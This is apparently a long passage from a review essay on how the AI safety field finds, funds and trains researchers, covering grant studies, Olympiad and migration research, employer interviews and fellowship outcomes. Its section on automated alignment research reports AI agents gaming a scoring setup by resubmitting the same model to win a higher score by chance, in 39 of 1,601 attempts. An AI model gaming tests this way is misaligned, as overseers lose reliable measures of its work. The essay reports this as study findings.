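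Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. They also made professors at every stage less inclined to hurry, which suggests that scientists race partly to win their next grant. Larger grants led people to expand what they were already doing, while smaller ones led them to explore. But making a grant 15 to 30 percent larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

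The professors didn't value time very highly either. Myers and Tham describe the value of a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years as

value = *α* × *A*^*γ* × *D*^(1 − *γ*)

where *α* differs between people and *γ* is the weight on money. They estimated *γ* at about 0.8. It follows that a small extension is worth, per extra year,

(1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ* × *A* ÷ *D*

which is a quarter of the grant's annual budget. Someone with $1 million over five years would give up about $50,000 for a sixth year, and $50,000 is also roughly the survey's average.

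Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. Longer grants alone may therefore not bring researchers back to hard questions, because a funder who offers long grants for slow work may only attract people who are already patient.

But the results may not apply well to AI safety. The professors were predicting their own behaviour and might act differently with a real grant. Their salaries also didn't depend on the hypothetical grant. An independent alignment researcher on a six-month grant loses an income when it ends, so extending it to two years provides some of the security that tenure gives a professor. That extension is also a fourfold increase, far larger than the changes that had small effects in the survey. The survey's finding about tenure suggests that this security is what makes a long grant useful to someone with a risky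 idea.

### When the money stops

Funding interruptions can be harmful even if the money eventually arrives. Tham (2020) found that laboratories whose NIH renewals came late cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month during the two years around the delay, and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the savings came from payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants cut less. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* argues that such swings also distort whom scientists hire and which questions they plan to study. A small AI safety organisation with one main funder would have little to fall back on during a delay, which is a reason for funders to tell grantees early whether they will renew.

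Even exceptional researchers can lose their funding. In 2025 the US government suspended research grants at UCLA, including funding for the work of Terence Tao, the mathematician whom Colbourn would have paid $10 million. The suspension didn't change Tao's ability, and he needs far less equipment than a biologist. But a leading mathematician's grants can also pay for meetings and support students and junior colleagues, who can't wait for a dispute to end as easily as a tenured professor can.

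The episode shows that a government can quickly worsen conditions for even a researcher as celebrated as Tao, for reasons unrelated to the research. It doesn't show how much mathematics the world lost, which would require a comparison with similar mathematicians over several years, and few people are similar to Tao. It also doesn't show that he or his colleagues would have accepted an offer from another field, though an institution that can promise steady support becomes more attractive when a university can't.

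### The price of a new topic

Colbourn's proposal depends on brilliant people changing subject for money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money that takes, using NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

For each competition, Myers knew how much money was offered, how similar the topic was to a scientist's earlier papers, and whether the scientist applied. If scientists apply to distant topics only when the reward is high, their choices can be used to estimate how much they must be paid to change topics. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for general readers, reports that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to accept a 30 percent change in research. Changes of that size are common in the data. Since applicants might not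 win, the prize would have to be larger than $4 million.

An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), expressed the cost differently. Myers considered a change of one standard deviation small, but it required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that more money attracted applicants to a competition, but much less strongly than similarity to its topic did. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile did.

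To see whether the winners did different work, Myers then compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four or five years.

Colbourn's $5 million looks modest beside these figures. It is only slightly more than the estimated price of a 30 percent change within biomedicine, and moving from number theory to alignment is surely a bigger change. The fading effects are also a concern, because a fellow might spend a year on alignment and then return to number theory, leaving alignment no better staffed than before.

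But a direct offer could work better than the estimate implies. NIH money pays for research, and most people would do more for a dollar of salary than for a dollar they must spend on laboratory supplies. Biologists who change topic may also have to abandon specialised equipment, which pure mathematicians don't have. And a recruiter needs only a few people to accept, so the price that would move an average scientist matters less than the price that would move the most willing. Some of those, like Tsimerman, may already be worried enough about AI to come for an ordinary salary.

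Myers also found that targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. The results therefore don't rule out paying people to move, but they suggest asking people whose work is already close, such as machine learning researchers, before offering large sums to someone in a distant field. He was surprised that no major funder seemed to offer scientists money just to change direction, without expecting papers straight away. Such a grant could cover a year's pay to learn alignment, with no output required, and needn't cost millions.

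### Olympiad contestants from poor countries

Students can change direction more easily because they have less to give up. They can also miss out on a research career, and the original LessWrong commenter believed this happens to many clever people in poor countries. To test this, researchers have to identify equally able people before their circumstances have affected who succeeds.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, and counted their doctorates, mathematics papers and citations up to 2015. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who all attempt the same six problems and can score up to 42 points. About half of the contestants studied came from high-income countries and 11 percent from low-income ones.

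Contestants' scores predicted their later achievement well. Those with more points were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they published more. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. This supports recruiting exceptional talent, since a test taken at 17 or 18 identified some of it. But only about 0.2 percent of contestants won a Fields Medal, so a recruiter who funded every contestant would mostly be funding people who never reach that level.

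Contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. The gap existed at every level of talent in the sample. Agarwal and Gaule roughly estimated that, without this gap, the contestants as a group could have produced 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations.

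A teenager who scores 30 points with little coaching is probably more talented than one who does so after years of it, so comparing students with equal scores may understate how much talent is wasted. The study also leaves out students whose schools never mentioned the Olympiad. Agarwal and Gaule regard their figures as a lower bound on the effect of being born in a poor country.

The talent might not have gone to waste if these people did something else valuable. In a passage in Mother Jones' *Too Much of the World’s Math Talent Is Going to Waste*, Agarwal and Gaule report that Olympiad contestants from developing countries were slightly more likely to take a doctorate in another subject, but not by nearly enough to close the gap. They couldn't rule out valuable careers outside research. For example, a contestant who leaves mathematics to build a company in Hanoi may be just as valuable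 to Vietnam.

The commenter was right, then, that some ability goes unused in research, even among teenagers whom an international contest has already identified. But although the contestants from low-income countries wrote a third fewer papers, they still produced a great deal, so surroundings reduced what talented people did without making talent irrelevant.

### Children who never meet an inventor

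The gaps are larger among people whom nobody has selected. Bell and colleagues (2019) studied all children born in the United States to see who grew up to hold patents. As Agarwal and Gaule report, children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama. Mathematics scores at about age eight also predicted who would become an inventor, so ability at school was one factor.

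Bell and colleagues emphasise exposure, the idea that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to think they could become inventors themselves. The difference between Massachusetts and Alabama fits this, but the two states also differ in wealth and schooling. *The Next Einstein Could Be From Anywhere* cites their estimate that American innovation could quadruple if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as men from high-income families. The estimate measures the gap and is not a forecast. No known programme would close the gap, and quadrupling the number of patents wouldn't necessarily quadruple their total value.

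AI safety could benefit from the same idea on a smaller scale. People can't choose a career they have never heard of, and many MATS applicants come through personal recommendations, which favours those who already know somebody in the field. Telling able students elsewhere about the field costs little. Introducing children to research would take much longer to produce researchers, since a ten-year-old who discovers research today might finish a doctorate around 2043. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years will have to look for talent among adults.

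### Olympiad medallists who move abroad

Migration works faster than schooling because it moves already talented people to places with good conditions. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) followed about 2,200 Olympiad medallists. It compared those who had moved abroad by 2016 with those who had stayed and had the same home country, score and contest year.

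Medallists who moved to the United States were four to six times as productive in mathematics as those who stayed at home, and those who moved to the United Kingdom were more than twice as productive. Both differences are far larger than the gap between rich and poor countries, and larger than any that Yan and Ni found among professors who changed university within the United States.

Much of the difference must come from which medallists move. A medallist who wants to be a mathematician has more reason to apply to Princeton than one who wants to run the family business, and matching on a teenage score can't correct for that. The data also exaggerate the gap, because Agarwal and colleagues could trace only 55 percent of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived in their home countries. A medallist who left research and has no online profile therefore counts as having stayed and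 published nothing, which lowers the average for those who stayed.

Agarwal and colleagues' survey of 610 Olympiad contestants is better evidence that something prevents people from moving. Among contestants from developing countries, 66 percent dreamed of studying in the United States and 25 percent did so. The survey also asked contestants to choose between hypothetical offers, such as Stanford without funding or New York University with it, and Cambridge without funding or Manchester with it. The researchers found that money was the main obstacle to studying in the United States, ahead of an unwelcoming climate for immigrants.

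They calculated that removing the financial barriers for top foreign students could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42 percent. This assumes that studying in the United States would help the new arrivals as much as it appears to have helped earlier ones, so the true figure is probably much lower. Scholarships could still be good value. If a degree costs $300,000, Colbourn's $5 million for one fellow would pay for 16 medallists to go to university. They would need years to become researchers, and many would choose other subjects, but a funder could learn more about them from their Olympiad scores than from most application forms.

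### The fee on new H-1B petitions

Foreign graduates who want to stay need permission to work. Many skilled foreigners enter or remain in the United States on an H-1B visa, for which the employer must file a petition. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee on new petitions.

A fee of that size is 2 percent of what Colbourn would have paid one fellow, and an AI company that badly wants a researcher can afford it. But it could cost a small nonprofit as much as another junior researcher for a year. This gives the companies an advantage over independent safety organisations in hiring from abroad. The fee matters less for the most celebrated recruits, because the United States has a separate visa, the O-1, for people of extraordinary ability. The able but little-known researchers whom advocates of better conditions want to reach are the most likely to lose out.

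The Olympiad studies don't show how much research the fee prevents. They concern the cost of a university education, which a student pays years before an employer files a petition, and the medallists in the migration study moved under earlier rules. Some of the people the fee keeps out of San Francisco may do equally good work in London or Toronto. A useful test would compare researchers who received job offers just before and just after the rule changed, and track where they went and what they worked on.

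## What hiring managers and funders report

AI safety employers see who applies, whom they turn away and which posts stay empty. Most of what they have said in public comes from two rounds of interviews by the MATS fellowship programme, in early 2024 and late 2025. AI systems improved a great deal in between, and some of the answers changed with them.

### Three types of researcher

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) draws on 31 anonymous interviews that MATS held with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. MATS wanted to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leaders, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas.

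They sorted researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, open new lines of research and link theory to experiments. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez, run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do the most good by managing people and projects. Few people fit only one type, and the types tend to blur with experience.

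| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted another connector. A small organisation typically exists because one connector had an idea and needed staff to pursue it, and a second connector would bring a different idea. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Funders of independent researchers also preferred proposals on a few established topics to proposals on many new ones.

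These preferences are weak evidence against Wentworth, who wants recruits to open new lines of research. Employers would probably have much the same preferences if he is right that most of the field works on the wrong problems. An employer with a research plan has little reason to hire someone who might replace that plan. A commenter on the post compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Several growing organisations also said that people with strong vision and taste seemed less willing to compromise, so they looked for cooperative people instead.

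A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, objected that managers were the team's most important hires and were hard to find. yams replied with an estimate that each manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. An organisation can therefore want a manager most and still need far more iterators than managers.

### How scarce supervisors lead to hiring by reference

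In 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS heard that many talented juniors were entering the field but employers had too few supervisors to take them on. The shortage also affects people who have never applied to MATS.

Funding a new post doesn't create time to train the person who fills it. Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own research direction and contribute straight away, which usually means senior people. Hiring mistakes are damaging because a struggling recruit takes up guidance that others need.

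Employers want strong evidence before taking that risk. They give most weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a reference from a colleague whose standards they know. Credentials, interviews and even publications count for less. So do ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships have become important partly because they let a known researcher watch a candidate at work. Capable people without a fellowship or contacts in the field have trouble providing this evidence.

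Each of these decisions makes sense for the employer, but together they exclude people who might do good work after a year of guidance. Better references would help employers choose between candidates, but wouldn't give anyone more time to supervise. Employers also disagreed about how long they need to assess someone. Some found three months too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people.

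Supervision and internal approval both limited growth. Some large organisations had room to grow but couldn't get more posts approved. AI companies also need people to build safety methods into their products, for example by reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding. MATS says nobody can study this work outside the companies, which mostly fill such posts with their own engineers.

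In governance, where MATS held fewer interviews, employers most often found that candidates lacked direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Employers thought people learn this by working in government offices, not from reading alone.

### Generalists and operations staff

In spring 2026, Kairos and Constellation, which run programmes for people entering AI safety, argued that the field's most severe shortage was of generalists such as programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. They drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people with the necessary competence, commitment and knowledge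 of AI safety.

Kairos and Constellation blamed a lack of training. They counted more than 20 research fellowships but only about seven for other kinds of work, with around 300 places in 2026. A junior researcher can move through a series of courses and fellowships, while a would-be programme manager has few ways to gain experience or prove competence. They also thought that each extra researcher now adds less than before, especially outside the top 10 percent. On this view, the field should be more selective about researchers and do more to train people for other roles.

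The size of the shortage depends on what employers require. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that organisations can usually fill finance and legal posts from outside the field, but want programme managers who already know the field. For senior operations posts, they mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission. Leaving such a post empty can also prevent an organisation from hiring researchers. The review found no solid evidence for the common belief that AI safety has too few founders.

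### Grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former AI safety grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate in March 2026 and has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and people in related roles raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The foundation often hires fewer people than it planned to, and in May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied.

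The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was sceptical. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't hire people for a month or two to give out millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgements, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does.

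The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wrote the post replied that a good organisation may still lack money because it wants other funders, its extra projects fall below the foundation's standard, or nobody has had time to investigate them. New staff would also spend much of their time looking for gaps in the field and finding founders to fill them, which is slower than judging applications. This explains the demand for staff, but the shortage also depends partly on how the foundation chooses to work. A funder that investigated less would need fewer grantmakers but would probably make more bad grants.

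Coefficient Giving has successfully hired grantmakers straight from university, but it can hire only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers. The shortage of supervisors therefore affects grantmaking as well as research.

### Insularity and the reasons for caution

Experienced people from other professions often describe AI safety as hard to enter. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another, with more than 20 years in public health, heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for the field. Yet MATS's interviewees said governance candidates lacked government experience.

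Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community in which researchers at companies and nonprofits often share friends, offices and funders. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) The article argues that these close ties narrow both hiring and research. For example, some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established literature and reinvent its methods.

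Employers have practical reasons to prefer people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from scratch, while hiring someone he knows is "just so much easier". AI-written applications have made vetting harder. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that the field loses a senior AI safety researcher's work when that person moves into grantmaking, and that experienced outsiders haven't always worked out. The grantmaker thought it was usually better to hire someone young who shares the mission and give them time to learn, though the grantmaker had also started this way. This is in effect an argument for developing people, but only those who already belong to the community.

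Employers who hire only people they know also can't find out whether they are being too cautious, because they never see how strangers would have done. One organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation far more efficient. This one case doesn't show whether others could learn as quickly without a lot of mentoring, and people in the field disagree about that.

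### What AI is doing to junior jobs

Some teams at AI companies told MATS that how they work had completely changed in three years. AI agents can now build whole software features, but senior engineers get more out of them because they notice when the code is badly designed. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out other people's plans and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most of the technical organisations also thought connectors would become more valuable within two years, though hardly any had wanted one in 2024.

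According to yams and colleagues, iterators develop taste by running many experiments and discussing them with others. If AI runs the experiments, juniors will get less of that practice, which could later leave the field short of people with taste unless employers find another way to teach them.

### Automated researchers and 28 humans

Anthropic has begun testing how much alignment research AI can do. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) starts from the claim that human researchers are the bottleneck, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. In the study, AI agents beat human researchers at finding ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

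A broader study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Three to five existing tests measured each behaviour. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

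share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A perfect score is 1, so a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brings no improvement on one of the tests scores zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and started again. The copies could see one another's results.

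The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues carried out these ideas and scored them in the same way.

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the AI closed 85 percent of the gap and six human proposals closed an average of 20 percent. The AI's best method was only 20 percent better than the best of those proposals.

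Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans couldn't see their results and try again. The AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck, so the highest score exaggerates how good the method is. The study also may not have included the strongest alignment researchers, and those at leading companies might have more time and resources. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine them.

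The AI did no better when it started from a human idea than when it chose its own direction. This doesn't show that research taste has become worthless, because the AI read the same published research in both cases, and people had already decided which behaviours mattered and how to measure them. For flattery, 98 percent of the AI's proposals used the same published technique. The study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, left out "well-characterized", an important limit on the result.

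Many important questions in alignment have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI systems on these questions could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts even when the tests were clear. In most of those cases, the AI resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

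If the results hold up, they weaken the case for hiring many people to improve scores on existing tests. An AI agent in the study cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while the human researchers received $150. The results strengthen the case for people who can design good tests and recognise when a high score means little, but they can't show whether the field should recruit or train them.

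### How reliable the interviews are

Both rounds of MATS interviews were small, and neither was a statistical survey. One person conducted, analysed and wrote up all 23 interviews in the later round, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, so employers it didn't know were unlikely to be included.

MATS doesn't name its interviewees, so outsiders can't tell how many took part in both rounds or also spoke to Kairos and Constellation. The field is small, so the overlap could be large, and several reports of the same shortage may reflect the views of a few dozen people who talk to one another. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that its evidence comes mostly from MATS and Coefficient Giving.

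These organisations also have something to gain. MATS trains researchers, and both of its reports ask for donations. Kairos and Constellation described the shortage of generalists in the same post that launched their programme to train them, and Coefficient Giving described the grantmaker shortage in a job advertisement. The claims may still be true, since people who keep hearing about a problem may well start a programme to fix it. MATS's main finding, that employers can't absorb junior researchers, is also slightly against its own interests, since it trains them.

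The forecasts deserve less confidence than the descriptions of current hiring. In 2024 the interviewees disagreed about future needs, and MATS hasn't formally checked how accurate the 2024 report was. The new interest in connectors could come from better AI, a different set of interviewees, or both. Records of how long jobs stay unfilled, what they pay and how recruits later perform would be better evidence than more interviews.

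### Too little talent or too little training

A shortage of senior people is consistent with both positions. Those who favour exceptional recruits can argue that few people will ever be able to choose good problems and lead others, however long they spend in the field. yams and colleagues accept that some iterators may never lead a team. They also say that MATS, which then had a ten-week research phase, depended heavily on choosing people already "90 percent of the way there". Connectors are even harder to produce, and most interviewees thought recognising one took weeks of conversation with several experts.

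The field's rapid growth offers a simpler explanation. The workforce nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so even if nobody had left, at most 36 percent of the 2025 workforce could have had three years' continuous experience in the field. Any science that grew this fast would be short of experienced supervisors, however talented its recruits were. Employers who hire only people who need little guidance prolong the shortage, because they train few new supervisors.

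A hypothetical example shows where the two explanations differ. Suppose that 100 senior researchers each guide six juniors, and that one junior in 20 becomes senior each year. The field then gains 30 senior researchers a year. That number falls to 15 if employers halve the number of juniors because AI can do their work, and rises to 60 if better training doubles the share who become senior.

People who think the field lacks exceptional talent expect the share of juniors who go on to lead research to stay near one in 20 whatever anyone does, so they would look for better juniors or recruit seniors from elsewhere. People who blame poor development expect better supervision to raise that share. Waldinger's results for doctoral students who lost their professors support the second view, but nobody seems to have measured the share in AI safety. A good test would take applicants who narrowly won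 or narrowly missed a place with a strong supervisor, and compare how many in each group were leading research several years later.

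## What the records of training programmes show

AI safety training programmes have records of who applied, how reviewers scored them and who got in, and they can usually find out where those people work now. This is most of the data needed to tell whether training makes better researchers or programmes simply pick people who would have done well anyway. No programme seems to have published such an analysis, so the available figures show more about who takes part than about how training affects them.

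### The route into the field

People often first hear about AI safety from a podcast, a book, a friend or a university group. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* sets out the steps that ideally follow. A newcomer takes an introductory course such as BlueDot's, goes to a conference or retreat, and gets careers advice. They then do technical training and a first research project, through programmes such as ARENA and SPAR, followed by a full-time fellowship and a job.

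People drop out at every step. Some apply to MATS with no experience and give up when they are rejected, though they might have had a better chance after an easier programme. Others move from one fellowship to the next without taking a job. One commenter on the post, a mid-career professional at a grantmaker outside the field, got serious about AI safety after seeing jobs at Coefficient Giving on LinkedIn. The foundation sent a kind rejection with detailed feedback, but no advice on where to go next. A college classmate who worked there had sent links to careers organisations, which led the commenter to a BlueDot course. Without the classmate's help, the commenter would probably have stopped pursuing AI safety.

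Few people seem to progress through a series of fellowships. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, by Chris Clay, examined 647 profiles of people from nine late-stage fellowships and found that only 12.4 percent had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1 percent did another afterwards. Clay relied on LinkedIn, and people may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

### What a fellowship provides

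MATS gives its fellows a mentor, office space, a stipend, a computing budget and a research manager. Longterm Wiki, whose summary appears to be machine-written, puts the stipend at $15,000 and the computing budget at $12,000. The mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows.

Research managers provide much of the day-to-day support. They talk to fellows and mentors, help plan projects, notice when someone is stuck and discuss what to do after the programme. Fellows estimate that this helps them get 18 percent more done. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, calculates that a manager with six fellows would then add about one extra fellow's worth of work (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). He considers the figures plausible but not obviously right. They are self-reported and appear in a post advertising the job. Even half that gain would be well above the 5 percent that the illustrative model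 assumed for better conditions.

A company can afford to spend more on each fellow. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a third-party summary, Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months and gives each about $15,000 a month for computing power. That comes to roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing, more than four times the MATS stipend and five times its computing budget. Anthropic's researchers also mentor the fellows closely.

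More than 40 percent of Anthropic's first group of fellows joined the company full-time, so the programme also serves as a four-month job trial, longer than most employers could arrange. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, which gives its fellows a wider choice of research and employers. An independent organisation that can't pay for its own fellowship depends on programmes like MATS to see candidates at work.

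The supervisor shortage doesn't always stop these programmes from growing. For the winter 2024–25 round, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows in total, but it expected to take only 80. Taking more would have required more money, space and staff, though MATS might not have wanted all 87 as mentors.

### How hard it is to get in

The claim that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants comes from research that hadn't appeared when *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cited it. Figures from individual programmes suggest that it is true of some but not all. Pivotal, a fellowship with 129 alumni, typically accepts around 3 percent and puts similar programmes between 1 and 5 percent. MATS is easier to get into than its reputation suggests. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives these figures for its summer 2026 round:

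| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the initial screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Low acceptance rates can exaggerate how hard it is to get into at least one fellowship, because people apply to several. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme accepts 3 percent of them. If nobody gets two offers, 150 people, or 15 percent, get a place.

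Applying still takes a lot of work. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one applicant's account of spending 22 hours on a single MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, and not getting in. Someone with a full-time job or children may not have 22 hours to spare, so a long application partly selects for people with free time.

The estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026 counts completed fellowships, including repeat ones. If about one fellow in nine does another fellowship, as in Clay's data, the number of new people entering the field is somewhat lower.

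### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 percent founded organisations in the field. Early results were weaker for a small group of fellows who had stayed for a further period of research in 2024. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and another 22 percent were doing some safety work. By December 2024, 17 percent had still not found a job. The 80 and 61 percent figures may both be right, since some people take longer than five months to find safety work and the definitions may differ.

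In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, between 83 and 100 percent of respondents from each MATS round worked at AI safety organisations. These figures come from an unsigned analysis by MATS (2026) that looks like an internal working paper, and its text gives a lower range of 50 to 80 percent or more. Among the 18 respondents from one recent round, 94 percent were at AI safety organisations and 100 percent were at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap or the data contain a mistake. Only 123 alumni chose to answer, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound.

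Clay also found that about 80 percent of alumni from the nine fellowships were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools and quick personal judgements to decide who counted, and he thinks his profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. He found 218 people from MATS, which claims 446 alumni. If 80 percent of those 218 work in the field, the share for all 446 could be as low as 39 percent if none of the missing people do, or as high as 90 percent if they all do.

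Other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters (2026) checked 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, said that 25 percent of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but didn't define such a role. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had less reason to.

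Funders may know more than the public does. Hazell (2025) wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that he was surprised by how good the returns looked after studying the numbers. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check how it estimated what would have happened without the programme.

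### Selection or training

A placement rate can't show how much a programme helped its fellows, because it also depends on whom the programme admits. For example, a famous programme might place 80 of its 100 fellows in AI safety jobs, when 75 of them would have found such jobs anyway. An obscure programme that recruits from outside the field might place only 50 of its 100 fellows, of whom 20 would have found such jobs without it. The obscure programme would have the lower placement rate but would have brought 30 additional people into the field, compared with 5 for the famous one.

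Even those people may not add to the field's output, because somebody else might have done the job equally well. Let *P*₁ be the number placed, *P*₀ the number who would have found jobs anyway, and *E* the share of those jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. The number of researchers added is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *E*

If *E* is one half, the famous programme adds 2.5 researchers and the obscure one adds 15. The formula ignores cases where the job would have gone to someone less able. To estimate *E*, employers would have to say who else they might have hired, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything about this. *E* probably varies by job. An experienced research manager is hard to replace, but an open junior post may have dozens of qualified applicants.

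MATS has tried to measure its effect by surveying alumni. Kidd quoted results from about two years earlier, in which 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. That figure combines "probably", a strong claim, with "possibly", a very weak one. Ten percent of alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. Fewer than half of the alumni replied.

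In the same survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. But they may still have needed a mentor, so their answer is better evidence about the value of the stipend than about that of MATS.

Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. One organisation like that could justify many fellowships that made no difference, though Hobbhahn can't know what he would have done without the programme. Kidd adds that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster, which matters a great deal if dangerous AI is only a few years away. Programmes also save employers the work of assessing applicants they don't know. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and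 21 with a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV helps someone get a job, but it adds to the field's research only if it helps employers make better choices.

### Comparing near misses

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. If the cut-off is 70 out of 100, people with 71 and 69 should be almost equally able, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in results at the cut-off. The European grant competition study described earlier used the same method.

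The study would work like this:

1. Programmes get permission to use old application scores and remove the names.
2. Researchers decide on the outcomes and the analysis before they see any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety after 18 months, followed by publications.
3. Somebody who doesn't know who was admitted looks up each person's career.
4. Researchers estimate how results rise with application scores on each side of the cut-off, and measure the gap where the two lines meet it.

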